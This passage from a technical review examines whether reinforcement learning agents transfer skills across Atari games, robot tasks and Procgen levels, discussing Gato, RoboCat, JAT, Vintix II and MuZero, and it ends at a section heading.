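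The results behind this average varied by game. One agent, pretrained with Reptile, had a clear advantage on Assault but did worse than the from-scratch agent on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Reptile is a meta-reinforcement learning method that looks for starting weights from which an agent can learn a new task in a few updates. The main purpose of the study was to compare such methods with ordinary pretraining.

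Mandi and colleagues also tried keeping only the image-processing layers and randomising the rest, as in scaled Q-learning. This made little difference, which they took as a further sign that Atari games may share little knowledge that a network can transfer.

The pretraining was probably too small to support such a broad conclusion. Each agent trained for 1 million steps, or 100,000 per game if ten games shared them equally, while Lee and colleagues had 100 million per game. The from-scratch agents also had a small advantage because they chose only from the actions that the new game used. The pretrained agents always had 18 actions to choose from, so in games that used fewer, they wasted some of their early practice on actions that did nothing.

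Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten games may be too few, and say they did not set out to show that pretraining beats training from scratch. The method itself was probably not at fault, because pretraining gave a clear advantage in their other experiments, on new levels of CoinRun, a Procgen game, and on new tasks for a simulated robot arm. In those experiments, the agent controlled the same character or arm throughout.

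### Transferring knowledge of the controls (2022)

In *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets*, Venuto, Yang and colleagues (2022) transferred a narrower skill than playing. Videos of people playing games are easy to find, but they rarely record which buttons the players pressed, and a network can't learn to imitate the play without that information.

Their method, ALPT, fills in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which actions the player took from a short sequence of frames. If the submarine in Seaquest is further left in the next frame, the player probably pushed the stick left. Inferring this should be easier than deciding whether moving left was a good idea, because it doesn't depend on strategy. The model also receives the frames after the action, which aren't available to a player choosing a move.

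Venuto and colleagues used five games: Asterix, Breakout, Space Invaders, Freeway and Seaquest. They treated one as the target and kept its action labels for only 10,000 steps, about 12 minutes of play. The inverse dynamics model trained first on the fully labelled source games together with the labelled target steps, then on the labelled target steps alone. It then labelled the rest of the target recordings, and a decision transformer learned to play from the labelled recordings.

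They report up to a fivefold improvement in game performance. The benefit remained even with a single source game that shared no actions with the target. In that case, the model can't have reused a link between a particular movement and a particular button. It may have learned something more general, such as which object on the screen responds to the player.

The target game was not strictly held out, because its frames and the 12 minutes of labels were part of the pretraining data. The researchers also chose the five games partly for their similar structure. Comparison with an agent that had its own inverse dynamics model but trained only on the target game isolates the effect of the other games.

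Inverse dynamics models and world models both capture how a game responds to its controls. An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the outcome that followed it, so it can't replace a world model in planning, where an agent has to predict the outcome of an action before taking it.

### Near and far games (2024)

The five games that Lee and colleagues held out all belong to familiar Atari types, so none tests transfer to a very different kind of game. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained on 50 games and tested separately on ten near games and five far ones. The near games had new images and scoring but required familiar skills, such as shooting or tracking. The far games worked differently from anything in the pretraining set. In Human Cannonball, for example, the player judges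 the path of a projectile, and in Klax the player matches and stacks colours.

They also compared what the network learned during pretraining. Every method used the same data and the same type of ResNet encoder, so differences between methods should come from the training objective:

| What the network learns from | Example of the objective |
|---|---|
| Single images | Reconstruct hidden parts of a screen |
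| Video | Recognise which later screen follows from an earlier one |
| Video with actions | Predict the player's action |
| Video with actions and rewards | Predict returns, as in CQL, or actions given a return, as in the decision transformer |

After pretraining, Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and trained new decision layers for each game, using either 50,000 frames of expert play or 50,000 steps of the agent's own play. They used three seeds.

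Objectives that used only images or video improved performance on the training, near and far games. Those that also used actions or rewards helped on the training and near games, but became less effective as games became less similar to the training games. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the features each objective makes the network learn to extract. Information about objects and movement is useful in almost any game, but features that predict points in a shooting game may not help in a game about stacking colours.

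This seems to contradict the two large 2022 studies, in which pretraining with actions and rewards gave better results than image-based methods. Part of the reason may be that the held-out games in those studies were all of familiar types, where Kim and colleagues would also expect such pretraining to help. The earlier comparisons were also less controlled. In the scaled Q-learning experiments, the Q-learning agent used a ResNet, while the network that reconstructed hidden parts of the screen was a vision transformer. Kim and colleagues used the same network design throughout, but they always froze the encoder, which may particularly disadvantage features that need adjusting to a new game.

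### Why the answers differ

| Experiment | Pretraining data | Data from the new game | Result compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisotto and colleagues | 13 games, 4 million frames each | 10 million frames of own play | Large gains on three of seven games, a loss on Robotank |
| Lee and colleagues | 41 games, 100 million recorded steps each | 1% of a recording | Gains, but mostly against a different algorithm |
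| Scaled Q-learning, offline | 40 games, up to 50 million recorded steps each | 1% of a recording | 45% higher on average |
| Scaled Q-learning, online | As above | 3 million frames of own play on game variants | Large gains, but poor results on Space Invaders, a new game |
| Mandi and colleagues | Up to ten games, 1 million steps in total | 100,000 steps of own play | Little difference |
| Kim and colleagues | 50 games, 200,000 recorded steps each | 50,000 expert frames or steps of own play | Gains that depend on the objective and the similarity of the games |

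The choice of test games cannot fully explain why Mandi and colleagues found so little transfer, because the two large offline studies also held out Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. The amount of pretraining is a more likely reason, but the number of steps per game isn't enough to explain the result, because Kim and colleagues found gains with only 200,000 steps per game.

Their steps were more varied, however, because they came from 50 games and from recordings spread over the first 10 million steps of a Deep Q-Network's training. The recordings include positions that a beginner rarely reaches. An agent that generates its own data for 100,000 steps sees almost only beginner's play, so its encoder has less to learn from.

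Transfer also depends on whether the agent learns the new game from recordings or from its own play. With recordings, scaled Q-learning's encoder helped on average across five games, including Space Invaders. When the agent had to learn Space Invaders by playing, none of the encoders worked well. Similarity to the training games can't explain this difference, because the game was the same. A good encoder makes it easier to learn from a successful episode, but an agent learning by playing must first achieve one.

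The Actor-Mimic results show that an agent can still benefit from pretraining when it learns a new game from its own play. After 1 million frames of Breakout, both pretrained networks scored above 16, while the randomly initialized network scored 1.2. Keeping every pretrained layer except the last may have helped them score their first points, but their training set also included a closely related game. Mandi and colleagues found no advantage in keeping the later layers, but they did so little pretraining that those layers may not have learned anything useful. An experiment that compared keeping and resetting the decision layers of a well-pretrained agent would help to distinguish between these explanations.

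Similarity has the clearest effect when everything else in the set-up stays the same. In the Actor-Mimic experiments, the same procedure produced a large gain on Video Pinball and a loss on Robotank. In the 2024 study, the benefit of learning from actions and rewards shrank as the games became less alike. Neither study measured similarity independently of the results. Parisotto and colleagues explained their successes and failures afterwards, and Kim and colleagues sorted the games by type. It would be hard to use either approach to predict whether pretraining will help on a particular new game.

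The evidence that visual features transfer is much stronger than the evidence that decision-making does. The scaled Q-learning study and the 2024 study both discarded the decision layers before fine-tuning, so their gains had to come through the encoder. Lee and colleagues kept the whole decision transformer. Comparing it with one trained from scratch, as the scaled Q-learning study did, measures the combined effect of all its layers and can't show whether knowledge of how to act contributed.

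## Transfer between unlike domains: Gato and its successors

Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was trained with one set of weights to play Atari games, control a robot arm and chat. Atari games all provide the same kind of image and accept the same joystick actions, but a robot arm supplies joint positions and takes motor commands, and a chat program takes in and produces only text. Tests of Gato can therefore show whether training in one domain helps in another that shares neither its inputs nor its actions.

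### One sequence for every kind of data

Gato is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 1.18 billion weights. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, usually short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. *A Generalist Agent* describes how the researchers put other kinds of data into the same form:

| Data | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into pieces of words | Integers from 0 to 31,999 |
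| Button presses | None needed | Integers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint readings and motor commands | Squeezed between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins | Integers from 32,000 to 33,023 |
| Images | Cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels | One vector for each patch |

Button presses share their integers with text, so the same number can stand for a joystick action or part of a word, depending on what surrounds it. The formula for squeezing joint readings is:

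F(x) = sign(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

A joint velocity of 2 becomes 0.52 and one of 20 becomes 0.75. This scaling keeps fine distinctions between small values while still giving large ones a bin. Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so they need no scaling before binning.

For each step of play, the sequence contains the observation, a separator and then the action. Gato's context window holds 1,024 tokens. An image of 80 by 64 pixels uses 20 of them and a larger one can use more than a hundred, so in some environments the window holds only a few steps of play.

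Gato learns by behaviour cloning, mostly from recordings of specialist reinforcement learning agents. The researchers found it best to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's top sustained return. For one sequence, the training loss is:

loss = −Σ m(l) log p(token l | all earlier tokens)

The mask m(l) is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else. If the network gives the recorded button press a probability of 80%, that press adds 0.22 to the loss. At 10%, it would add 2.3. Images and joint readings add nothing, so Gato, unlike a world model, is not trained to predict what the environment will do next.

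Many tasks share a body and controls. The Meta-World tasks, for instance, all use one simulated robot arm, and Gato gets no label to tell them apart. The researchers instead used demonstrations to identify the task. They began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is often visible. In tests, Gato receives the opening of a successful demonstration and continues from there.

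A demonstration in the prompt identifies a task that Gato has already learned. In early tests, demonstrations of new tasks from unfamiliar environments did not significantly improve its performance. The researchers attributed this to how little of a demonstration fits into Gato's 1,024-token context.

Gato's training set had 604 tasks: 596 control tasks and eight collections of text or images. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the tasks, on a scale where random play gets 0% and the specialist whose recordings Gato trained on gets 100%. It averaged 93% on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and 91% on DeepMind Lab, but only 31% on Atari. These scores don't measure transfer, because Gato only copied specialists that had learned from rewards and might have fallen short of them even if it had trained on one task.

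### Four held-out tasks

To measure transfer, the researchers kept four tasks out of pretraining. In cartpole swing-up, from the DeepMind Control Suite, a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. In the Meta-World assembly task, a robot arm fits a part onto a peg. The DeepMind Lab task is to collect green apples before a gold one. The fourth task is the Atari game Boxing.

Each condition needed its own pretraining run, so the researchers used a smaller version of Gato with 364 million parameters. They trained one network on all the data except the held-out task, and another only on data from the same domain as that task. A third trained on text and images with no control tasks, and a fourth started from random weights. They then fine-tuned each network on between one and 1,000 recorded episodes of the held-out task. They drew three series of these episodes, because a single demonstration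 can be unusually good or bad to learn from.

| Held-out task | Best starting point | Effect of adding other domains to same-domain data | Text and images alone, compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | All data | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data | Slightly better | Worse |
| Apples in DeepMind Lab | All data or same domain | No visible difference | Better |
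| Boxing | Random weights | No benefit over random weights | Worse |

The study's best evidence for transfer between domains comes from the cartpole and assembly tasks. Networks trained on everything learned both tasks better than networks trained only on the Control Suite or only on Meta-World. The advantage on assembly was small, but it appeared with every amount of fine-tuning data tested.

The extra gain probably came from other simulated bodies rather than from Atari or captions. Cartpole and assembly supply numbers rather than images, and both run in a physics simulator, as do the dozens of walking and hopping bodies elsewhere in Gato's training set. Training on text and images alone didn't help on cartpole and hurt performance on assembly. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because no condition left out only the other simulated bodies.

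The apple task shows the reverse pattern. DeepMind Lab data alone brought the network close to the maximum score of 19, leaving little room for other domains to help. Text and images did help here, and the researchers suggest this is because DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural, so the network could reuse what it had learned from photographs.

Two details of the method affect how reliable the results are. The researchers tested each network every 100 updates, smoothed the scores over five tests, and reported the highest smoothed score. This favors networks whose scores fluctuate and hides any later decline. They also used the same low learning rate for every network, including those that started with random weights. A low rate suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, so some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may reflect a weak baseline. That would make the Boxing result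 more surprising, since the networks that started with random weights still did best there.

### Does Boxing look too different?

*A Generalist Agent* suggests that transfer to Boxing was difficult because the game looks very unlike the rest of the data. The apple result gives this some support, since photographs seem to have helped most with scenes that resembled them. The explanation also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that learning to predict a player's actions, as Gato does, helps less on games that are less like the training games.

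But unfamiliarity doesn't explain why pretraining did harm, just as it doesn't explain Parisotto and colleagues' loss on Robotank. The pretrained networks may have learned ways of acting in other games that the fine-tuning was too short or too weak to remove. One of these networks had been pretrained only on Atari, on about fifty other games with the same screen format and joystick, and it still did worse than a network with no pretraining.

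In Nauman and colleagues' experiments, joint training on 26 games greatly improved play at Boxing. Their agents had to discover how to land a punch by trial and error, and practice on other games may have helped with that. Gato's networks didn't face this problem because they learned by copying demonstrations.

*A Generalist Agent* cites work by Rusu and colleagues, who attributed poor transfer between Atari games to differences in appearance, controls and strategy. A single held-out game, Boxing, can't separate these causes. Redrawing Boxing in the style of a game from the training set while keeping its rules would test the effect of appearance alone. Holding out ten or twenty games would show whether Boxing is typical.

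### Twenty-three games or forty-four

Gato reached at least the average human score on 23 Atari games. The researchers also trained a network of the same design and size on only the 51 Atari games in their standard set, and it beat the average human on 44. On the other seven, the agents whose recorded play it learned to copy had scored below the human average themselves, so it could hardly have done better.

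Both networks learned by imitation and had the same number of weights, so this is a fairer test of joint training than the comparison with the reinforcement learning specialists. It suggests substantial negative transfer, but a count of games is a crude measure because it changes when a score falls from 105% to 95% of the human score and not when one falls from 300% to 110%.

The cause is harder to establish. The other 550 or so tasks may have interfered with learning Atari through conflicting updates, or taken up weights needed for it. Gato also trained less on Atari, with 9.5% of its training sequences coming from the standard games and another 10% from a second set of Atari games. If the Atari-only network trained for as many steps as Gato, it had about ten times as much practice on the 51 standard games.

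Even so, Gato saw the standard Atari recordings many times. It trained for a million updates on batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 524 billion tokens. About 50 billion of these came from the Atari recordings, which contain only 1.26 billion tokens, so Gato went through them about 40 times on average. More updates might still have helped, but it seems unlikely that lack of exposure explains why Gato fell short in half of the games.

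Limited capacity is a plausible reason that Gato trails an Atari-only network on Atari games. The researchers trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger versions did better after the same amount of training. They concluded that a bigger Gato might catch up on Atari, and said they had kept it small so that it could control a real robot in real time. But the size comparison averages results over all domains, and a bigger Atari-only network might improve just as much.

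Two further experiments would help to separate the causes. Training an Atari-only network for a tenth as long would show how much Atari's share of the training data matters. Enlarging the generalist and the Atari-only network equally would show whether the gap between them shrinks with capacity. Any gap left after accounting for both factors would be better evidence of conflict between the tasks themselves.

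### Stacking blue on green

Pretraining helped Gato learn a new stacking task on a real robot arm. Its pretraining data included about 15,000 real and 387,000 simulated episodes in which the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. The researchers then had a person steer the arm for 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect 500 demonstrations of putting the blue block on the green one. After fine-tuning on these, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. That network usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never left a stable stack.

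The gap is so large that pretraining almost certainly helped. Part of it may instead come from the simulated demonstrations of the new task that the researchers added to Gato's fine-tuning data, since they describe the baseline only as trained on the blue-on-green data. More importantly, the old and new tasks used the same arm, cameras and kind of block. Gato had to transfer its grasping and stacking to other colours and shapes, a much smaller step than transferring skill at Atari to a robot.

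A separate test in simulation suggests that training on unlike domains did not help and may have hurt. The researchers fine-tuned 364-million-weight networks to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The network trained only on block stacking did best overall. One trained only on the DeepMind Control Suite also beat the network trained on everything, both without fine-tuning and after a lot of it. *A Generalist Agent* concludes that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to a robot.

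### The case against Gato's generality

In May 2022 *Gato's Generalisation*, a LessWrong essay written to play devil's advocate, argued that these results show much less than the word "generalist" implies. According to the essay, the main pattern in the fine-tuning results was that Gato learned quickly after pretraining on closely related tasks, slowly without such pretraining, and worse than from scratch when the pretraining was a distraction, as in Boxing.

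The essay also objects that four held-out tasks, only one of them from Atari, are too few to establish general ability. All four came from domains that Gato had trained on, so none was an unfamiliar kind of task. The author considers Gato no more general than the collection of specialists it copied, and conjectures that it mostly routes tasks through separate internal pathways and has no general planning core.

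Another objection is that pretraining may help without teaching anything relevant. Random weights may be badly scaled, and almost any training may move them into a range where a network learns faster. The essay calls this "burn-in". It could explain why photographs and text helped on the apple task, but not the results on cartpole or assembly, where the network trained on text and images was just as thoroughly burnt in and gained nothing. To find out what the images contributed, the author proposed pretraining runs that left out all image data, including games with images.

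The complaint about the number of tasks is hard to answer, because with one task per domain, an unusual task can't be distinguished from a general rule. The claim about relatedness fits most of the results, but it needs a broader definition of "related". Data from outside the domain helped on cartpole and assembly, and photographs helped on the apple task even though they involve no actions. The benefit seems to have depended more on a shared feature, such as similar physics or images, than on whether the researchers had assigned two tasks to the same domain.

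### RoboCat: more tasks of the same kind

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) kept Gato's transformer but dropped Atari and text from the training tasks. RoboCat controls several kinds of robot arm, real and simulated, and learned 240 variations of tasks such as stacking, lifting and inserting objects. Its instruction for each task is a picture of the finished result. Besides the next action, it learns to predict the image five steps ahead, which improved its performance.

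For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same size, RoboCat-lim, on a narrower set of 98 stacking and building tasks. The full RoboCat outperformed it on those 98 tasks, even though the wider training could have caused interference. The full RoboCat also learned new insertion and removal tasks better when fine-tuned.

The extra tasks, however, closely resembled the original ones. They included colour combinations and objects that the researchers had held out from RoboCat-lim, as well as more tasks on real robots. Some of the new data came from earlier versions of the agent that had been fine-tuned on new tasks and then left to practise. The result is good evidence of positive transfer between similar manipulation tasks, but it does not test transfer between unlike domains.

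RoboCat also provides some of the evidence on capacity that Gato's Atari comparison lacks. Bousmalis and colleagues compared it with image-recognition networks that they had fine-tuned separately on individual tasks. The full RoboCat had 1.18 billion weights, while the best two single-task networks had 438 million and 197 million. A 364-million-weight RoboCat, smaller than the larger of those two, at least matched the single-task networks at building pyramids but did worse at building towers. The full RoboCat beat them at both. Joint training therefore reduced performance on a hard task in the small network but not in the large one. The designs also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

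Comparisons with Gato are less informative. On a benchmark of stacking real blocks, RoboCat averaged 80%, Gato 78% and a specialist 79%. The averages are close, but RoboCat beat Gato by 87% to 58% on one set of blocks and lost by 68% to 96% on another. On the blue-on-green task, RoboCat-lim reached 88% after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations, against Gato's 60%. This gain can't be credited simply to leaving out Atari and text, because Gato's pretraining didn't include those blocks, although it had extra simulated episodes for fine-tuning, and the two agents processed images differently.

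The most demanding test used a robot arm with a three-fingered hand. Each of its actions requires 14 numbers, whereas the arms in training needed at most seven. Without fine-tuning, RoboCat-lim never succeeded. The full RoboCat lifted a gear in 56% of attempts after fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations and in 86% after fine-tuning on 1,000, while the image-recognition networks did very poorly. Experience with other arms evidently helped with a new one, but only once the network had learned the new controls.

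### JAT: an open version of Gato

In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) trained an agent, JAT, on a mixture of domains like Gato's and publicly released their data and network. JAT is about a sixth of Gato's size. It uses one vector for each observation and one for each action, regardless of image size, so it can take in about 19 times as many steps of an Atari game at once as Gato can.

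JAT exceeded the average human score on 21 Atari games. Its average Atari score relative to the specialists was 31.1%, almost the same as Gato's 30.9%, but the two studies normalized scores against different specialists, and Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution in comparing the two results. On Meta-World, JAT averaged 62.8%, against 87.0% for Gato, and failed completely on some tasks. JAT gets no demonstration at the start, and the Meta-World tasks share the same observation and action spaces, so it may have lacked the information to identify the task.

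On BabyAI, JAT reached 90% of the specialist's score after 30,000 of its 250,000 training steps. The researchers suspect that learning each of these very similar tasks helped with the others, but say they have no proof. The tasks may instead be easy to imitate. Training a separate network on each BabyAI task would have distinguished the two explanations.

One experiment did vary a single part of the method. Gato's loss ignores observations, whereas JAT also learns to predict them:

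loss = κ × observation loss + (1 − κ) × action loss

JAT learns to predict the next observation as well as the next action, and a weight κ sets how much observation prediction counts in training. On six tasks from different domains, setting κ to 0.005 raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the specialists' score, while setting it to 0.5 lowered performance. Predicting observations can therefore help or interfere with learning to act, depending on its weight. JAT is still not a planner, because it never uses these predictions to compare actions.

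Gallouédec and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no work that had demonstrated transfer between domains. Gato's cartpole result comes closest, but its gain may have come entirely from other physics tasks.

### Vintix II: learning a task from its context

The agent in *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) learns new tasks from examples or from its own attempts while it runs, without changing its weights. It has 928 million weights and was trained on 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, robot hands, and heating and cooling systems in buildings.

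In training, the network receives up to about 4,000 shuffled records from one task, each giving an observation, the action taken and the reward that followed. Many of the records come from deliberately worsened play. The network also receives one new observation and has to predict what an expert would do there. Since the records are its main source of information about the task, it learns to infer from them which actions bring rewards.

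To choose an action, the network starts with random numbers and adjusts them step by step into an action that fits the context. This lets it represent several good options. If half the experts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts only the average action would steer straight into it. This network can instead choose left or right.

The researchers held out 46 tasks. When the agent received expert records of a held-out task, it achieved 102% of the expert's score in driving, 100% and 92% in two of the control domains, and 78% in managing energy use in buildings. It also scored higher than its predecessor, *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025), on held-out robot tasks. Without expert records, the agent learned from its own attempts and did about as well in eight of the ten domains, but worse on Meta-World and the robot hands.

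These are strong results on new tasks, and Gato had not managed this kind of learning from context. But every held-out task came from a domain in the training set, so the results don't show that the ten domains helped one another. An agent trained only on driving might do just as well on new driving tasks. The main comparisons are with earlier multi-domain agents, so they can't rule this out. Testing it would require a comparison with the same network trained on one domain at a time.

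The design also restricts where transfer could happen. Gato passes every domain through the same token system, but Vintix II has a separate encoder and decoder for each group of tasks with the same observations and actions, so the groups share only the transformer between them. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the agent from transferring to an entirely new domain, because it would have no trained encoder for the observations or decoder for the actions.

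## New levels and new games: what Procgen separates

Polubarov and colleagues tested Vintix II on new tasks from familiar domains, but a task can be new in very different ways. An agent that can handle a maze with its walls in unfamiliar places may still fail at a game with unfamiliar rules. In Procgen, a program generates the levels while the rules of each game stay fixed, so researchers can test performance on new levels separately from performance on new games.

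The usual measure of generalisation to new levels is the generalisation gap, which is the agent's score on its training levels minus its score on unseen ones. The gap compares one agent on two sets of levels, so it doesn't measure transfer. To measure transfer between levels rather than between games, we can compare agents that trained on different numbers of levels. If an agent that trained on 500 mazes does better in a new maze than one that trained on 100, the extra 400 mazes helped.

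### Sixteen games with generated levels

Procgen's 16 games are based on familiar types of game. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in Heist, a thief collects coloured keys to reach a gem behind locks. Leaper resembles Frogger, Chaser resembles Ms. Pac-Man, and Miner resembles Boulder Dash. CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper are platform games. In StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder and CaveFlyer, the player shoots from a ship. The player eats smaller fish in BigFish, steers through gaps to collect fruit in FruitBot, and throws balls at enemies in Dodgeball.

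The generator sets each level's layout and graphics, and where and when its enemies appear. Mazes, for instance, range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. But in every maze, walls block the mouse, and it earns the reward by reaching the cheese.

Every game shows the agent a 64 by 64 pixel image and accepts the same 15 actions, but the games have less in common than this suggests. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that only 4 to 11 of the actions have distinct effects in any one game. In Miner, for example, three actions move the robot left.

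Under the standard protocol, researchers train a separate agent for each game, then test it on the full range of levels with no further training. For training, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 levels and 200 million steps at the hard setting, or 200 levels and 25 million steps at the easy one. Recent work still follows this pattern. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes a world model trained on 200 levels per game, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the first 200 levels for training and later ones for testing. In both, the test levels come from games the agent was trained on.

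### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for MuZero, a planning agent, averaged over all 16 Procgen games at the hard setting. A score of 0 is roughly what an agent can get without seeing the screen, and 1 is close to the maximum.

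| Training levels per game | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The results for 10 and 100 levels each come from a single training run, but the trend is too large to be noise. The training score barely changes, so all four agents would look equally good if judged only on training levels.

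Cobbe and colleagues found that in many games, adding more levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which easier levels teach skills that the agent needs for harder ones. In each of eight games, they also picked one difficult level where random play almost never finds a reward. Agents that trained on that level alone scored zero after 200 million steps. Training on other levels of the same game can therefore make a level learnable, much as training on other Atari games seems to have led IMPALA's joint agent to its first points in Freeway.

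A further experiment imitated Atari training. The agent always started at the same level and moved through a fixed sequence, returning to the start when it failed. It became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, its scores fell sharply, and they concluded that it had learned almost nothing general about the game's levels. An agent with a high Atari score may have a similarly narrow skill.

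### Better than random?

A score on unseen levels needs a random-play baseline, as does a zero-shot score on a new game. Keshari measured random play on the same levels as trained agents in eight Procgen games. The agents trained for only 8 million steps at the easy setting, so their scores are little evidence of what longer training could achieve. In Heist, they averaged 2.88 on unseen levels, against 3.15 for random play, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the score on training levels to 6.94, about twice the random-play baseline, but did not improve play on unseen levels.

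The result can also depend on how the agent turns probabilities into actions. In Miner, agents that sampled actions from their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on unseen levels, five times the floor of 1.17. The same networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action was better. A comparison between two agents could therefore appear to show transfer, or a lack of it, only because the researchers tested them differently.

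### What planning added on unseen levels

MuZero learns a world model without predicting images. It converts recent screens into an internal state, then learns to predict how each action would change that state, what reward would follow, and how promising the result would be. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. The search results also serve as training targets for the network.

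Anand and colleagues compared it with a Q-learning agent that used the same kind of network and similar training, but had no model or search. They also built agents with some of MuZero's parts. All trained on 500 hard levels per game for 30 million frames:

| Agent | Mean score on unseen levels | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning with a world model | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
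| Q-learning with a world model and image reconstruction | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero with contrastive learning | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

The Q-learning agent with a world model learned to predict five steps ahead but didn't use the predictions to choose its actions. Learning to predict still raised the agent's score from 0.36 to 0.45, presumably because it forced the network to learn better features. MuZero's further gain, from 0.45 to 0.50, came from using the model's predictions to choose actions.

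Even this smaller gain reflects more than looking ahead during play. Anand and colleagues use "planning" to cover both searching before a move and training on the results of the search, and they did not separate the two effects. They also say that very shallow planning, perhaps a single step, may be enough in these games.

Each of the last three agents in the table had an extra self-supervised task, which needs no rewards. In image reconstruction, the network redraws the screen from its internal state; in contrastive learning, it picks out the true future screen from a set of others; and in self-prediction, it predicts its own internal description of that future screen. All three tasks improved MuZero, and the contrastive version matched ordinary MuZero's final score with a third of the data.

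With image reconstruction, the Q-learning agent scored 0.54, higher than ordinary MuZero, although it never searched. MuZero with the same addition scored 0.57, and its lowest run matched the Q-learning agent's highest. Most of the improvement on new levels therefore seems to have come from learning to predict the game, and a smaller part from using those predictions to plan.

Planning can also make an agent worse if its model is poor. In FruitBot, MuZero scored 0.31 on unseen levels, while plain Q-learning scored 0.69. Adding reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57, which supports the researchers' explanation that model errors had accumulated during the search. But better average predictions do not help in every game. Contrastive learning raised MuZero's score in Plunder from 0.17 to 0.94 but lowered it in Dodgeball from 0.77 to 0.29.

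Self-supervision also needed varied data, because an agent can't learn which features of a maze matter in general from only a few mazes. With only 10 training levels, all versions of MuZero scored between 0.07 and 0.13 on new levels. With 100, ordinary MuZero scored 0.29 and the self-supervised versions scored between 0.40 and 0.47.

Maze is an exception to the good average results. MuZero scored 0.58 on its training mazes and −0.25 on new ones. The cheese is worth 10 points and an agent that can't see the screen averages 4, so MuZero solved about three in four training mazes but only about one in four new ones, which is worse than playing blind. Looking ahead should be especially useful in a maze, but 500 training mazes were not enough for MuZero to learn a way of finding routes that worked in new ones. None of the self-supervised versions scored above zero on new mazes either.

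### The same ingredients on new robot tasks

Anand and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. When only the position of the goal changed, Q-learning and MuZero both succeeded almost every time. In the harder tests, the agent trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted others it had never practised. The arm and its physics stayed the same, but the agent had to do something different with an object, such as pushing it instead of picking it up.

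| Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks without further training, but both usually failed. Adding reconstruction to MuZero made little difference, and the other forms of self-supervision made its performance worse. When MuZero was pretrained on 10 tasks, adding contrastive learning reduced its zero-shot success rate from 26.5% to 17.0%, and its success rate after fine-tuning from 94.1% to 60.0%.

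The pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch, which the researchers describe as weak positive transfer. The table can't show whether training on more tasks would help, because every agent trained for 50 million frames in total. Agents with 45 tasks therefore had much less practice on each, and they performed worse even on those tasks.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The model had learned only from situations that arise in the training tasks, so it may have been inaccurate elsewhere. Since it was trained to predict rewards, it may also have mainly captured features that mattered for those tasks. Even with a perfect model of the arm's movements, an agent would have to discover by trial and error which outcome a new task rewards, and MuZero's memory of only 15 frames may have made this harder.

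The results count somewhat against the feature-based explanation. If the main problem were that the network ignored everything irrelevant to its training rewards, image reconstruction should have helped, because it does not depend on rewards. A more plausible obstacle is that the agent must discover what earns reward in the new task. It does not have to do this on an unseen Procgen level, because the coin or the cheese has the same value as before.

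### Twelve games for training, four for testing

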